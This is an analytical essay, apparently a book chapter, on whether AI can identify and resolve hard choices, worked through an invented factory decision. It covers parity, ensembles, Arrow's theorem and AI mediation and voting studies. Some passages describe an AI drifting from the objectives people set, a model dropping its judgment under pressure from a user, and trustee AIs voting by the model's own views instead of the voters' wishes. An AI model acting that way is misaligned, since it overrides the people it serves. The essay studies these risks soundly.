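People who have heard all the evidence may still have no exact figure for what a job is worth. They might be sure that €1,000 a year is too little and €500,000 too much, but be unable to say why €26,000 would be more accurate than €24,000. Suppose that, after a long discussion, the directors of the invented firm accept any carbon price from €200 to €400 a tonne and any value for a job from €20,000 to €30,000 a year.

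Some of their comparisons are still easy. Retrofit is better than Keep only if carbon costs more than €480 a tonne, which is outside the range. Keep and Automate are harder to rank. At €200 a tonne and €30,000 a job, Keep is better by €5 million a year, but at €400 a tonne and €20,000 a job, Automate is better by €6 million.

### The small-improvement argument

If neither option is better, the board might conclude that the two are equally good. Philosophers use the small-improvement argument to show that this doesn't follow. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, explains it with a choice between apple pie and lemon sorbet, which he takes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Applied to the factory, it has five steps:

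1. Keep is neither better nor worse than Automate.
2. Keep would be better than it is now if it cost €99 a unit instead of €100.
3. The cheaper Keep is still not better than Automate, because Automate remains ahead by €5 million a year at €400 a tonne and €20,000 a job.
4. If Keep and Automate were equally good, anything better than Keep would also be better than Automate.
5. Keep and Automate are therefore not equally good.

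A real tie is much easier to break. If the board had chosen exactly €300 a tonne and €26,000 a job, Keep and Automate would both score €94.2 million, and a saving of one cent a unit would put Keep ahead. With the ranges, neither option comes out ahead at any cost for Keep between €94 and €105 a unit.

Hard choices can be minor. Wang's example is choosing between a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's buildings. The choice between Keep and Retrofit involves €12 million a year but is easy given these ranges.

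Critics question step 3. In the factory example it follows from the ranges, so anyone who thinks a job has a single correct price can reject it.

### Four accounts of the difficulty

Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, describes options like these as on a par. They can be compared and are in the same neighbourhood of value, but neither is better and they are not equal. *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, by Cheng, reports a February 2025 talk in which Chang said that people can commit to such an option by putting themselves behind some feature of it, which makes the option more valuable than it was before. The factory's board could commit to being a firm that stands by its town, and would then have a new reason to choose Keep. It could also drift into Keep because nobody wanted the trouble of changing anything. If Chang is right, there is no answer until the board commits, so a faster computer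 can't find it sooner.

Other philosophers think such options are incomparable, meaning that no comparison holds between them. Chang accepts that a coin toss would then be permissible, so a computer could make the choice as well as the board could. But she denies that the options in hard choices are incomparable. One of her reasons, as Goodman explains, is that people facing a hard choice sometimes rationally conclude that they have most reason to take one of the options. Her other argument works by small steps. If Keep cost €200 a unit, it would be plainly worse than Automate, and therefore comparable with it. Its cost could then fall a euro at a time. If one small change on one criterion can never make a comparable pair incomparable, Keep is still comparable with Automate when its cost reaches €100.

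*Parity and Comparability* objects that this premise may assume what Chang needs to prove. The factory example shows why the premise is open to dispute. Automate beats Keep under all the acceptable weights as long as Keep costs more than €105 a unit, so if Keep's cost falls from €105.50 to €104.50, Automate no longer wins under all of them. Chang would say that Keep was worse than Automate and is now on a par with it. Someone who believes in incomparability would say that the two are now incomparable, and no calculation could show which view is right.

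A third view is that "better overall" is vague in the way "tall" is. There may be no fact about whether a man of a certain height is tall, and likewise no fact about whether Keep is better than Automate. *The small improvement argument* (2008) maintains that the argument of that name can't distinguish incomparability from this kind of vagueness, though other philosophers have rejected the objection. If the difficulty is vagueness, the board may make the term precise however it likes, for instance by valuing a tonne at €300 and a job at €25,000. Automate then comes out €0.5 million ahead, and a program can apply the same figures at every plant the firm owns. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, also treat the hard choices in designing AI systems as a matter of vagueness, and want developers to work them out with the people affected.

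The last account denies that there are any hard choices in the strict sense. It holds that either one option is better or they are exactly equal, and we don't know which. Wang calls this a minority position. The usual reply is that some choices stay hard even with full knowledge. Someone who has tasted both the pie and the sorbet knows all there is to know about how much he enjoys each, and may still find it hard to choose. Wang cites Sartre's story of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and looking after his mother, and says the choice would have been just as hard if the student could have predicted the results exactly.

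The reply is more convincing for desserts than for factories. Nobody knows better than the diner how the pie tastes to him, but a director may well be wrong about how much a job matters in a town he rarely visits. The board's ranges may be wide partly because its members are ignorant of such things, and better evidence might narrow them. If that evidence raised the lowest acceptable carbon price to €370, Automate would beat Keep throughout those ranges. This is the only account on which more computing could uncover an answer that already exists, but someone would still have to know what kind of evidence to look for.

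### A hard limit on AI

Goodman thinks that parity puts some decisions permanently out of AI's reach. Machine learning needs an objective function, a formula that reduces everything good and bad about a result to one number. Of any two numbers, one is larger or they are equal. When two options are on a par, neither is better, but they aren't equal either, so no objective function can represent them correctly, however much data or computing power the developers have. The AI company DeepMind has a well-known ambition to solve intelligence and then use it "to solve everything else". Goodman argues that if Chang is right, hard choices would be left over.

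Russell has proposed building machines that start out unsure about human values and learn them by watching what people choose. Goodman replies that this assumes people already have a reward function for the machine to discover, whereas their preferences may not exist until they choose.

Goodman's main example is an algorithm that recommends job applicants and is meant to treat men and women fairly. Researchers have proposed more than 20 definitions of a fair algorithm, and several of the main ones can't generally be met at the same time. He concludes that some of these definitions are on a par, that only people can commit to one of them, and that leaving that commitment to AI would be "unconscionable". In *Computing Apples and Oranges?*, Sahlgren and Laitinen also use recruitment to compare what different views of incommensurability imply for machine learning.

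Showing that options conflict isn't enough to show that they are on a par. Keep and Retrofit conflict, since one is cheaper and the other is cleaner, yet the board can easily rank them. Similarly, definitions of fairness are incompatible because no algorithm satisfies them all, but one definition could still be best for hiring nurses or for approving loans.

It is also unclear exactly what machines can't do. Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, points out that an algorithm that picks an option in a hard choice would be easy to write. The algorithm couldn't discover which option is best, but if no option is best, a factory's directors can't discover it either. Kozlovski objects that people who delegate hard choices to such an algorithm give up authorship of their own lives. That may be a good reason for someone to choose his own career, but it gives much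 less reason to expect that a factory's directors would choose better than a program.

In his 2025 article *Apples and oranges*, the legal scholar Allan McCay argues that an AI system might surpass people at many mental tasks but still be unable to resolve conflicts between incommensurable values rationally. He would call such a system "super-ish" rather than superintelligent. He expects the problem to slow, but not stop, the automation of legal work, which involves trade-offs such as justice against efficiency. It would also make alignment harder, since developers would need to align a system that has to choose between outcomes it can't compare on one scale.

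McCay's argument requires a rational way to settle these conflicts that people can follow and machines can't. If a coin toss is permissible, a machine that picks at random is no less intelligent than a person who does the same. In *An incommensurability benchmark* (2026), McCay accepts that models may improve and asks how to measure this. He suggests a kind of Turing test, in which a judge traditionally tries to tell a machine's answers from a person's. Such a test would favour a model that imitates how people write about difficult decisions. A better test might use several versions of the factory decision to check whether the model separates easy pairs from hard ones and still does so after a €1 saving.

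### Why an optimiser can't tell a hard choice from a tie

Wang reaches a narrower conclusion than Goodman by looking at how optimisers work. He divides the difficulty into two problems. The first is identifying a hard choice, which means telling it apart from a tie and from a clear preference. The second is resolving it by forming a preference through deliberation, without new information about the options.

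A weighted sum can't identify a hard choice because it always produces either a winner or a tie. At €300 a tonne and €27,000 a job, the program scores Keep €0.5 million above Automate. The board can't see from that result that other weights it finds just as acceptable would reverse the ranking.

Pareto methods avoid weights, but they don't distinguish hard choices from easy ones or from ties. Keep, Automate and Retrofit are all on the Pareto frontier, although the board finds it easy to choose between Keep and Retrofit and hard to choose between Keep and Automate. Two options can also both be on the frontier when someone values them exactly equally, as a shopper might value a basket with more apples and one with more oranges. Wang points out that nobody expects a Pareto method to choose. He objects that the program used to make the choice afterwards usually combines the criteria into one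 score, so the distinction is lost at that step.

Developers can measure how evenly a system spreads its probabilities over the possible actions, but an even split does not reliably indicate a hard choice. A system may give Keep and Automate 50% each because it rates them equally, or because its forecasts for both are poor.

Wang derives three alignment problems from this:

- Blockage. Experts could agree completely about which values matter and also agree that no exact set of weights is correct. A system that needs exact weights then can't be aligned with what they believe.
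- Untrustworthiness. If Sartre's student had found his choice easy, we would think something was wrong with him, and we may feel the same about a machine that never finds any choice hard.
- Unreliability. A system that learns from people's choices assumes that each choice expresses a preference, which is false when the choice was hard.

The blockage problem would remain even if everyone agreed, but it doesn't affect every moral theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher James Griffin's idea of "trumping", in which any amount of one value outweighs any amount of another. A board that thought jobs trumped carbon could program a strict priority for jobs and never face a hard choice between the two. But few people hold that view about jobs, so most boards would run into the problem.

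The worry about trust is weaker. The student's hesitation matters because it shows what he cares about, but people don't judge a spreadsheet by whether it hesitates. Wang points out that ordinary software has never been able to identify hard choices, yet people have long let it make decisions for them without complaint. He thinks it would be a double standard to hold the same inability against AI. The difference, in his view, is that people give AI systems more general tasks and supervise them less closely. An ordinary program ranks the six factory plans once, using fixed weights that the board can check, whereas a system that runs the plant might make a hundred such trade-offs a week without anyone knowing.

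### What choices don't reveal

Suppose a director chooses Keep over Automate. On Wang's analysis, he may have preferred Keep from the start, found the choice hard and picked Keep arbitrarily, or found it hard and come to prefer Keep by thinking about what kind of firm he wanted to run. Someone who sees only the choice can't tell which happened.

The difference matters because standard theory allows large inferences from small choices. Goodman gives the example of a diner who chooses apple pie over lemon sorbet. Under the theory, we can infer that she considers the pie at least as good, and predict that she will also prefer pie with whipped cream to sorbet. If the desserts are on a par, neither conclusion is safe. Similarly, a program would infer from the director's choice of Keep that he values 500 jobs at least as highly as €4 million and 30,000 tonnes of CO2 a year. If it then applied that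 rate at 200 similar plants, it might be basing company policy on an arbitrary choice.

Reward models have the same weakness. If people choose Keep half the time because they find the choice hard, the logit formula gives Keep and Automate equal scores. Making Keep one cent a unit cheaper would then be enough for the model to score it higher, even though the people it learned from might still find the choice hard if the saving were €5.

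Researchers could look for hard choices by making one option slightly better and seeing whether people respond, but responses to small changes are difficult to detect. If half of the respondents chose Keep at first, the coefficients from the earlier invented choice experiment imply that a €1 saving would raise Keep's share only to 52.5%. Researchers would need about 6,300 answers to each version of the question to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. A €5 saving would be a better test, because the formula predicts a rise to 62%, while people with the board's ranges would still be undecided.

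Wang doubts that choices alone could ever identify a hard choice. He seems right that they can't distinguish a hard choice from ignorance, since someone who doesn't know which option is better may also ignore a small saving. But improving one option should break an exact tie, so if it were still chosen 50% of the time, that would at least be evidence against a tie.

A survey could also ask people directly, offering "neither is better, and they are not equal" as an answer alongside "equally good" and "don't know". Wang thinks most respondents couldn't tell these answers apart without training. A small group of trained experts could, but they wouldn't represent the public.

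### Several scores and a unanimity rule

Wang's own proposal for identifying hard choices comes from a theory by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz. They hold that two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one, and compare a person in this position to a jury whose members rank the options differently. In Wang's system, the jurors are scoring formulas, each a weighted sum with slightly different weights. If every formula ranks the same option higher, the system prefers that option, and if every formula gives a tie, it treats the options as equal. If the formulas produce different rankings, it treats the choice as hard.

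Computer scientists call a group of models that work together an ensemble. Most ensembles take a vote, because they are meant to give the best prediction. Wang requires unanimity instead, because he wants the system to detect disagreement. He doesn't build or test the system, but the invented factory is simple enough to try it on. The four formulas below use the ends of the board's ranges.

| Weights (invented) | Keep | Automate | Relocate | Retrofit | Compromise | Winner |
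|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €200 a tonne, €20,000 a job | 94 | 94 | 93 | 101 | 95.6 | Relocate |
| €200 a tonne, €30,000 a job | 86 | 91 | 92.5 | 93 | 90.2 | Keep |
| €400 a tonne, €20,000 a job | 104 | 98 | 107 | 106 | 103 | Automate |
| €400 a tonne, €30,000 a job | 96 | 95 | 106.5 | 98 | 97.6 | Automate |

(Scores in millions of euros a year; lower is better.)

An option that beats another in all four rows also beats it at every point between those rows, because the scores change linearly. Keep beats Retrofit in every row, so the system correctly classifies the choice between them as easy. It classifies the choice between Keep and Automate as hard, and still does if Keep becomes €1 cheaper.

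The rule also finds that Relocate comes first at the lowest acceptable weights, although it leaves only 50 jobs and has the highest emissions. It wins in only about 1% of the acceptable range. An ordinary ensemble with its formulas spread evenly over that range would give Automate 58% of the votes, Keep 41% and Relocate 1%, and return Automate as the best option. If the developers of a small ensemble picked 100 pairs of weights at random, there would be a 38% chance that none of the pairs favoured Relocate.

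Compromise never comes first, but no other option beats it in all four rows. This problem doesn't come up in Wang's example of Lisbon and Barcelona, which has only two options. If the system listed only the options that win under some acceptable weights, the board would see Keep, Automate and Relocate. Removing only the options that some other option always beats would keep Compromise on the list too. The longer list seems better here, since a weighted sum can never select Compromise and the board may have a good reason to avoid extremes.

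Even in a hard choice, the computer can help by narrowing the options. If it found a way to cut Keep's cost to €99 a unit, Keep would be at least as good as Relocate and Compromise in every row. That would leave only Keep and Automate to choose between.

The rule can call a choice hard even when little is at stake, which is the opposite fault to a single score's, since a score hardly ever reports a tie. Suppose one version of a plan costs €12,000 a year more than another and emits 40 tonnes less, or €300 for each tonne avoided. The formulas disagree about which version is better, so the system calls the choice hard, although the wrong choice would cost the board at most €4,000 a year at any acceptable price. A firm would want the system to settle such cases itself and report only those with a lot at stake. Keep and Automate is one of those, because the wrong choice could cost the equivalent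 of €5 million or €6 million a year.

The result also depends on who sets the ranges. If the lowest acceptable carbon price were €220 instead of €200, Relocate would never come first. A director who wanted to close most of the plant could argue for the lower figure, and the argument might sound like a technical detail. The limits of a range are as exact as any single weight, and nothing explains why €200 is acceptable and €199 is not. The ensemble is still better than one arbitrary price, because moving a limit slightly usually changes only a few results near it. But people have to choose the acceptable range, because the ensemble can't derive it from the data.

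Engineers already use similar calculations in robust optimisation, which looks for options that do reasonably well under many possible conditions. A common version would choose Automate over Keep, because Automate is never more than €5 million worse, while Keep can be €6 million worse. Wang says his proposal differs because robust optimisation assumes that one set of weights is correct but unknown, while he assumes that no set is correct.

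That difference affects how the table is interpreted but not what it contains. The table would also be the same for someone who thinks "better" is vague, since the range could stand for all the acceptable ways of making the word precise. The board can therefore use the rule without first deciding which philosophical account is true. The accounts differ over what the board may do next, which might be to commit itself, toss a coin, choose a figure by decree or look for more evidence.

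The example also weakens Goodman's limit. A program with a single objective function can't represent a hard choice, but a program that uses four formulas can, even one as simple as a spreadsheet.

### Handing the choice back to people

Chang wants machines to recognise hard choices, then stop and wait for a person. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a one-year project in which she and other engineers and philosophers are trying to build this into simplified test systems. In recruitment, the system would apply the employer's criteria and flag any two candidates who were on a par. The hiring committee would decide what mattered most, and its decision would change how the algorithm handled later cases. Goodman leads a related early-stage project that would do something similar for military commanders. Russell is taking part, although Goodman has criticised Russell's approach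 to learning human values.

In *Ruth Chang*, a February 2026 interview in Cherwell, Chang argues that letting a machine choose between two permissible options can still be harmful. She compares it to well-meaning parents choosing their child's career and home. None of their choices need be bad, but a child who followed them all would end up living the parents' idea of his life. She adds that redesigning AI to recognise hard choices will be expensive.

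The comparison doesn't fit a factory very well. A person who commits to philosophy instead of law mostly decides about his own life. The directors can commit the firm to its town, but the 500 workers and the people affected by the emissions haven't committed to anything. Chang's account may explain how the board could gain a reason to choose Keep, while leaving open whether the board was entitled to decide for everyone else.

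Stopping to ask a person is also impractical for some machines. Wang points out that a self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its passenger would be dangerous, and that automated trading and parts of healthcare would have similar problems. A board that decides a factory's future once in ten years has plenty of time to consider it. But if a firm uses one system for 200 plants, its directors might get dozens of requests a month, and when tired they could start approving whichever option appears first.

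When nobody is available, the system can pick at random or resolve the choice itself. Picking at random is quick and sometimes fair, but the system's choice then doesn't follow from its objectives. Wang thinks this would make it harder to hold a system responsible, if that ever makes sense. To resolve a hard choice in his sense, the system would have to change its own objectives through deliberation, as Sartre's student might have come to care more about the war than about his mother. Existing systems can adjust their objectives only within limits that people have set. Wang isn't sure people should remove those limits, because a system free to revise its objectives could move away from the ones people wanted it to have.

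This part of the argument assumes that people resolve hard choices, but they may often just pick an option and explain it afterwards. A director who voted for Keep because the meeting was running late might later sincerely tell a newspaper that the firm had always put its workers first. Goodman cites a study which found that choosing changes infants' preferences in much the same way as adults'. He uses it as evidence that preferences can be unsettled until someone chooses. But infants have presumably not committed themselves to a way of life, so the finding also suggests that a preference can follow a choice without any deliberation.

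Goodman goes further and treats inconsistency as a mark of agency, partly because people answer the same question differently when researchers ask it in different ways. People did this in the road safety experiment, but it is hard to see their reversal as an exercise of agency, because they were responding to the form of the question, which the researchers had chosen.

Later decisions give some evidence of whether a commitment was real. If the board chose Keep because it was committed to local jobs, it should be willing to make a similar choice elsewhere. After the decision, the ensemble could help check this by dropping all the weights that favoured Automate or Relocate, which would leave about 41% of the original range. Suppose a second plant could save €2 million and 24,000 tonnes a year by cutting 500 jobs. That choice would have been hard under the original ranges, but all the remaining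 weights favour keeping the jobs. A board that cut them anyway would have to explain what was different about the second plant or admit that it had no settled view. If the directors had only tossed a coin at the first plant, though, they would need to say so, because the program should then keep all the original weights.

### Language models that call a choice hard

A current language model asked to choose between Keep and Automate may well reply that the decision is difficult, list the reasons for each option and ask what the firm cares about most. Wang thinks Goodman and Chang overlook this ability. But he excludes language models from his own argument because he doesn't think they choose between options. A model that recommends Lisbon for a holiday has no holiday to take or money to save, and it produces its answer by predicting text. His claim about optimisers therefore doesn't apply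 directly to language models.

He also doesn't accept experiments on language models as evidence that they can identify hard choices. Studies of their economic preferences usually assume, as the logit formula does, that the model either prefers one option or is indifferent, so they can't detect any other relation between the options. Studies of dilemmas show what models do when principles conflict, but principles also conflict in easy choices, such as the one between Keep and Retrofit.

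Excluding language models makes Wang's argument simpler but leaves out the systems that many boards would consult. The exclusion is also harder to defend when a language model can act. Wang replies that a model connected to other software still works by predicting text. That may settle whether the model deliberates, but if it can order the machinery for the Automate option, the workers lose their jobs whether or not it deliberated.

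For a board that only wants a warning, a label that reliably marked hard choices would be useful even if the model didn't deliberate to produce it. Wang accepts that a model could in principle learn to predict which choices people find hard, but doubts that this would work in practice because the training data rarely separate hard choices from ties and uncertainty. He also regards predicting the label as very different from thinking about the values involved.

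The more immediate risk is that the label means little. A model trained to sound balanced may call almost any trade-off hard, including Keep against Retrofit at prices the board has already ruled out. It may also stop calling a choice hard when a user with a strong opinion asks. The board can test for both problems by giving the model its ranges and asking about pairs it has already worked out. On the factory's figures, the model should call Keep against Retrofit easy and Keep against Automate hard, whichever option is listed first. If Keep's cost falls to €99, the model should still call Keep against Automate hard, but at €93 it should choose Keep. Passing would show that the model can apply the board's ranges, which the four formulas in the table can also do. The model might be more useful before the board has any ranges, when the board could use it to question the directors about why they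 would accept €200 a tonne but not €150.

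## Whose values count and who decides

So far the directors of the invented firm have set every weight. Their decision also affects the workers, the customers, and the people harmed by climate change, most of whom live far away or aren't born yet. Suppose the board gives each of these three groups one vote, and each cares only about its own criterion. Customers want low costs because the firm passes any savings on to them.

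Automate then wins every head-to-head vote by two to one, and the workers lose 500 jobs even though they took part in a fair vote. The people harmed by emissions prefer Automate to every alternative. Customers agree with them over Keep, Retrofit, Compromise and Patch, and workers agree with them over Relocate.

A vote of this kind doesn't measure how much each group gains or loses. If Automate cost one cent a unit less than Keep and emitted one tonne less, it would still beat Keep by two to one. The town would then lose 500 jobs to save €10,000 and one tonne of CO2 a year.

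### Averaging people's weights

The board could instead ask each group for its prices and average them. Suppose all three groups care at least a little about every criterion.

| Group (invented) | Price of a tonne | Value of a job | Favourite option | Keep's lead over Automate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | €50 | €5,000 | Relocate | −€3 million |
| Workers | €100 | €70,000 | Keep | +€28 million |
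| People harmed by emissions | €750 | €15,000 | Automate | −€19 million |
| Average | €300 | €30,000 | Keep | +€2 million |

Automate would still win every head-to-head vote, but averaging picks Keep, because the workers' preference is stronger than the other two combined.

Averaging also rewards exaggeration. If the people harmed by emissions claimed €1,050 a tonne instead of €750, the average would rise to €400 and Automate would win. Using the middle of the three prices would prevent this, because raising the highest figure doesn't change the middle one. But the middle prices are €100 a tonne and €15,000 a job. At those prices Relocate wins, even though two of the three groups rank it last among the five efficient options.

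The same opinions can therefore lead to Automate, Keep or Relocate, depending on how the board combines them. Giving each group an equal share is also a choice. If the board gave each person an equal share instead, 800 workers would have almost no influence over a decision that slightly affects billions of other people.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Voting can also leave no option that beats all the others. Suppose Automate is no longer available and Retrofit would employ 799 people, one fewer than Keep. If each group again votes on its own criterion, Keep beats Retrofit, Retrofit beats Compromise, and Compromise beats Keep, all by two to one. If the board puts two of these to a vote and then the winner against the third, the option left until last always wins, so whoever sets the order can choose the result.

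In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether a better rule could avoid such problems. He wanted a rule that turns individual rankings into a group ranking and meets five conditions:

- It works whatever rankings people have.
- It ranks all the options, without cycles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
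- No single person gets their way on every pair of options regardless of what the others want.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule meets all five conditions. The example shows roughly why. Any ranking of Keep, Retrofit and Compromise without ties must go against the majority on at least one pair, so one group gets its way on that pair against the other two. By the fourth condition, that group must get its way on the pair whenever the groups split in the same way. Arrow showed that it must then get its way on every pair, whatever the others prefer, which makes it a dictator. His full proof also covers rankings with ties.

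A group can avoid the theorem's result in several ways. Majority voting works well between two options, or when people's preferences are orderly enough, for example if everyone has a favourite carbon price and likes other prices less the further they are from it. The middle voter's favourite then beats every other price. A group can also give up the fourth condition and accept that removing a losing option may change the winner, as removing Relocate did when the board scaled its criteria from 0 to 1.

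The theorem doesn't apply to averaging weights, because averaging uses the strength of people's preferences as well as their rankings. But averaging assumes that a million euros means as much to one group as to another, which is doubtful when some people are much richer than others.

More computing power doesn't help, because a rule that meets all the theorem's conditions is logically impossible. A computer can collect preferences from far more people, measure how strong they are and warn the board about a cycle, but somebody still has to decide which condition to give up.

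### Experiments in which AI proposes the decision

Researchers have nevertheless trained AI systems to find proposals that groups of people will accept. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that designed a rule for sharing money. In each round, four players received coins and chose how many to put into a common fund. One player always received 10 coins, and the other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10. The fund grew by 60%, and the rule divided it among the players. After playing ten rounds under each of two rules, the players voted on which to use for a final round, with real money at stake.

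The researchers trained simulated players to imitate people. They then trained a program to design the rule that would win the most votes from the simulated players, and tested that rule on new human players.

| Rival rule | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for everyone | 66.2% |
| Shares in proportion to coins contributed | 60.8% |
| Shares based on the fraction of their own coins that players contributed | 54.5% |
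| A rule trained on simulated players who only maximise their winnings | 57.2% |
| Decisions by trained human referees | 63.3% |

The human referees were 61 former players who practised for about an hour and earned £2 for every vote they won. The AI's rule rewarded poorer players for contributing a large share of their money, and gave almost nothing back to anyone who contributed less than about half of theirs. It did not win when the starting amounts were most unequal, taking 47.4% of the vote against its closest rival, though the difference was not reliable.

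Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a system trained to win votes could favour a majority over a minority. In their game, though, the majority had a selfish reason to treat the richest player well. The rule trained on purely self-interested players gave very little to the richest player, who soon stopped contributing, and everyone ended up poorer. The factory's workers lack this protection, because customers and people harmed by emissions can benefit from Automate without the cooperation of the 500 who lose their jobs.

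Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, had a language model mediate between people who disagreed about British policy questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The procedure had four steps:

1. Each member of a small group, usually of five, privately wrote an opinion.
2. The system drafted many possible group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and used a voting rule to pick the ones to show.
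3. The members ranked these statements and wrote criticisms of the winner.
4. The system revised the statement, and the members ranked the new versions.

In a direct comparison without the criticism stage, participants preferred the system's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were participants whom the researchers had trained and promised a bonus, not professionals. Three further groups of participants preferred the revised statement to the original in 64% to 68% of cases. Members' views also moved closer together after mediation, but not when people only exchanged opinions.

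These are good results for a system that helps people talk to each other, but it is easier to agree on a statement than on what to do about a factory. Everyone in the town could endorse "the firm should cut emissions while protecting workers" and still disagree about the 500 jobs. Outside judges also saw no significant difference between the system and the human mediators in how fairly they summarised opinions or whether they included the minority's view. Arrow's theorem also applies to the system, since it uses a voting rule to choose its statements.

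*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) describes a conflict between wide participation, careful discussion and political equality. A language model could ease this conflict by letting many more people take part in a mediated discussion.

### Delegates and trustees

An AI system could also vote on people's behalf. Political theorists distinguish delegates, who vote as their constituents would, from trustees, who vote for what they think is best for their constituents. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two using four models from OpenAI and Anthropic and 100 invented American voters.

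As a delegate, the model predicted how each voter would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how well off the voter would be under each outcome in the short and long term, then voted based on a weighted sum of those estimates. For a worker at the invented factory, the model might score Keep at 60 in the short term and 50 in the long term, and Automate at 20 and 70. If the trustee put more than two-thirds of the weight on the long term, it would vote for Automate, which would eliminate the worker's job.

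The researchers also asked each model for its view of every policy. On issues without expert agreement, such as the minimum wage and immigration, the delegates' votes matched the model's view for 57% to 65% of voters, depending on the model. The votes of trustees that put most weight on the long term matched it for 72% to 83%. The change was much larger for some voters than for others.

| Invented voters | Delegate votes matching the model's view | Trustee votes matching it |
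|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

On issues where experts largely agree, trustees usually moved towards the experts' view. Support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. Fulay and colleagues see this as a benefit to weigh against the bias on contested issues. But the models' own views matched the experts' on every issue with expert agreement, so the same drift towards the model's opinion could explain both results. A language model also invented the voters, so nobody could ask them whether they felt well represented.

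A factory worker whose AI trustee votes for Automate would have good reason to ask whose judgement it followed. The trustee might have identified a long-term benefit that he had overlooked, or it might just have applied the model's preference for lower emissions.

### Who is entitled to decide

One argument for delegating a decision to a machine is that the results would be better. Edmund Burke, whom Fulay and colleagues quote, told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owes them his judgement and betrays them if he follows their opinion instead. If a program's judgement were better than the directors', insisting that the directors decide would leave people worse off for the sake of a principle.

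This argument is strongest where people agree on what a good result is. If two programs allocate the same livers and one prevents more deaths without being worse in any other way, few patients would care who designed it. At the factory, the groups disagree about what a better result would be, so nobody can show that the program does better until someone decides how much a job counts.

Others argue that people are entitled to a decision by someone who can answer for it, however accurate the machine is. An opinion article in The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, imagines a man who misses a deadline because he is in hospital. An AI system correctly applies the rules and recommends refusing his request. He needs to know who decided and whom he can ask to reconsider. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) recommends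 that a specific person answer for every decision that a language model contributes to.

Making someone responsible for a decision achieves little if that person hasn't understood it or can't change it. It may be enough for someone to answer for the rule without approving each case. A minister answers for a tax formula that a computer applies to millions of people, provided that people can appeal if they think the result is wrong. For the factory, one director could answer for the values of €300 a tonne and €30,000 a job, explain them to the workers, and hear objections before the machinery arrives.

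Dobbe and colleagues argue that the vagueness of words like "safe" has to be settled politically. They extend Chang's account of hard choices, which concerns one person or authority weighing options, to groups whose members differ in interests and power. Someone who thinks a vague term has an exact but unknown boundary will want the machine to learn more about people's preferences. But if no such boundary exists, observing people for longer won't reveal one, and whoever writes the formula sets it for everybody else.

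They therefore want the people affected to have a say when developers define the problem, choose what to measure, set the objective and use the system. People should be able to object, propose changes and, where possible, leave. At the factory, this might mean letting workers challenge the use of a simple job count before any program ranks the plans.

Dobbe and colleagues' account is less helpful when dissent persists. They want developers to keep the option of not building the system, but the factory's board has no neutral option, because doing nothing means choosing Keep and its 50,000 tonnes a year. At some point the board, a court or an elected body has to end the argument, and the losing side needs a reason to accept the result.

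### A method for weighing harm and benefit

Philosophers have tried to combine calculation and public discussion in one procedure. de Fine Licht and Folland (2025), in *AI in Public Decision-Making*, designed theirs for officials who are deciding whether to use an AI system. It has five steps:

1. Officials list the possible harms and benefits, and use questionnaires to measure effects on people's moods, satisfaction with life and sense of purpose.
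2. They give each harm and benefit a weight.
3. They check whether the system is accurate, fair, lawful and possible to explain.
4. They eliminate any option that another option beats on everything, or that does worse under every reasonable reading of a vague word such as "fairness".
5. If several options remain, the people affected discuss them and then vote. Officials publish their reasons and allow appeals.

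The weights in step 2 come from scores of 1 to 5:

harm = severity × (6 − inevitability) × (6 − redundancy)

A harm is redundant if it would have happened anyway. Benefits use the same formula, but officials divide the result by 1.5 because many philosophers think the reason not to harm someone is stronger than the reason to provide an equal benefit. In one example from the paper, a serious harm (4) that is mostly avoidable (2) and would not otherwise happen (1) scores 4 × 4 × 5 = 80. A moderate benefit (3) that is likely to happen regardless (4) and is partly redundant (3) scores 3 × 2 × 3 / 1.5 = 12.

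The formula is easy to misuse because the scoring key printed with it runs in the opposite direction from the example, so that 5 means fully avoidable. The paper's hypothetical scores for a Dutch welfare scandal follow the key, with 5 for severity, 4 for inevitability and 5 for redundancy. Although de Fine Licht and Folland treat this as a case of high concern, the formula gives it a weight of only 10. Reversing the last two scales raises the weight to 100, and a program would calculate either figure just as readily.

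The formula has two further problems when applied to the factory. It has no term for the number of people affected, so 5 lost jobs and 500 lost jobs could score the same unless officials allow for the difference in the severity score. The result also depends on which plan the board uses as its starting point. If it starts from Keep, Automate's 500 lost jobs are a harm and its lower emissions are a benefit, which the board divides by 1.5. If it starts from Automate, Keep's extra emissions are the harm and its extra jobs are the benefit. Switching from the first starting point to the second divides the weight of jobs relative to carbon by 2.25, although the plans are the same.

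The later steps are more useful. Step 4 removes poor options without exact weights, much as the unanimity rule did for the board's ranges, and step 5 leaves the remaining disagreement to the people affected. The final vote can still produce a cycle. De Fine Licht and Folland acknowledge that the method is untested and propose trials in public agencies.

### Three ways to divide the work

If the board wants a computer's help but also to remain responsible, it could choose from a list of efficient plans, set weights for the computer to apply, or approve the computer's recommendations.

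**The machine lays out the best available trade-offs and people choose.** The directors make most of the value judgement at the end, when they can see how each plan would affect jobs and emissions. Some of it comes earlier, when somebody chooses the criteria and decides which plans to show. Nobody can read 491,578 plans for the Amazon, so whoever cuts the list to ten strongly influences the result. Tired directors may also reject plans on a single figure or judge similar plants differently. This arrangement suits a large decision that a board makes once, such as the future of its only factory.

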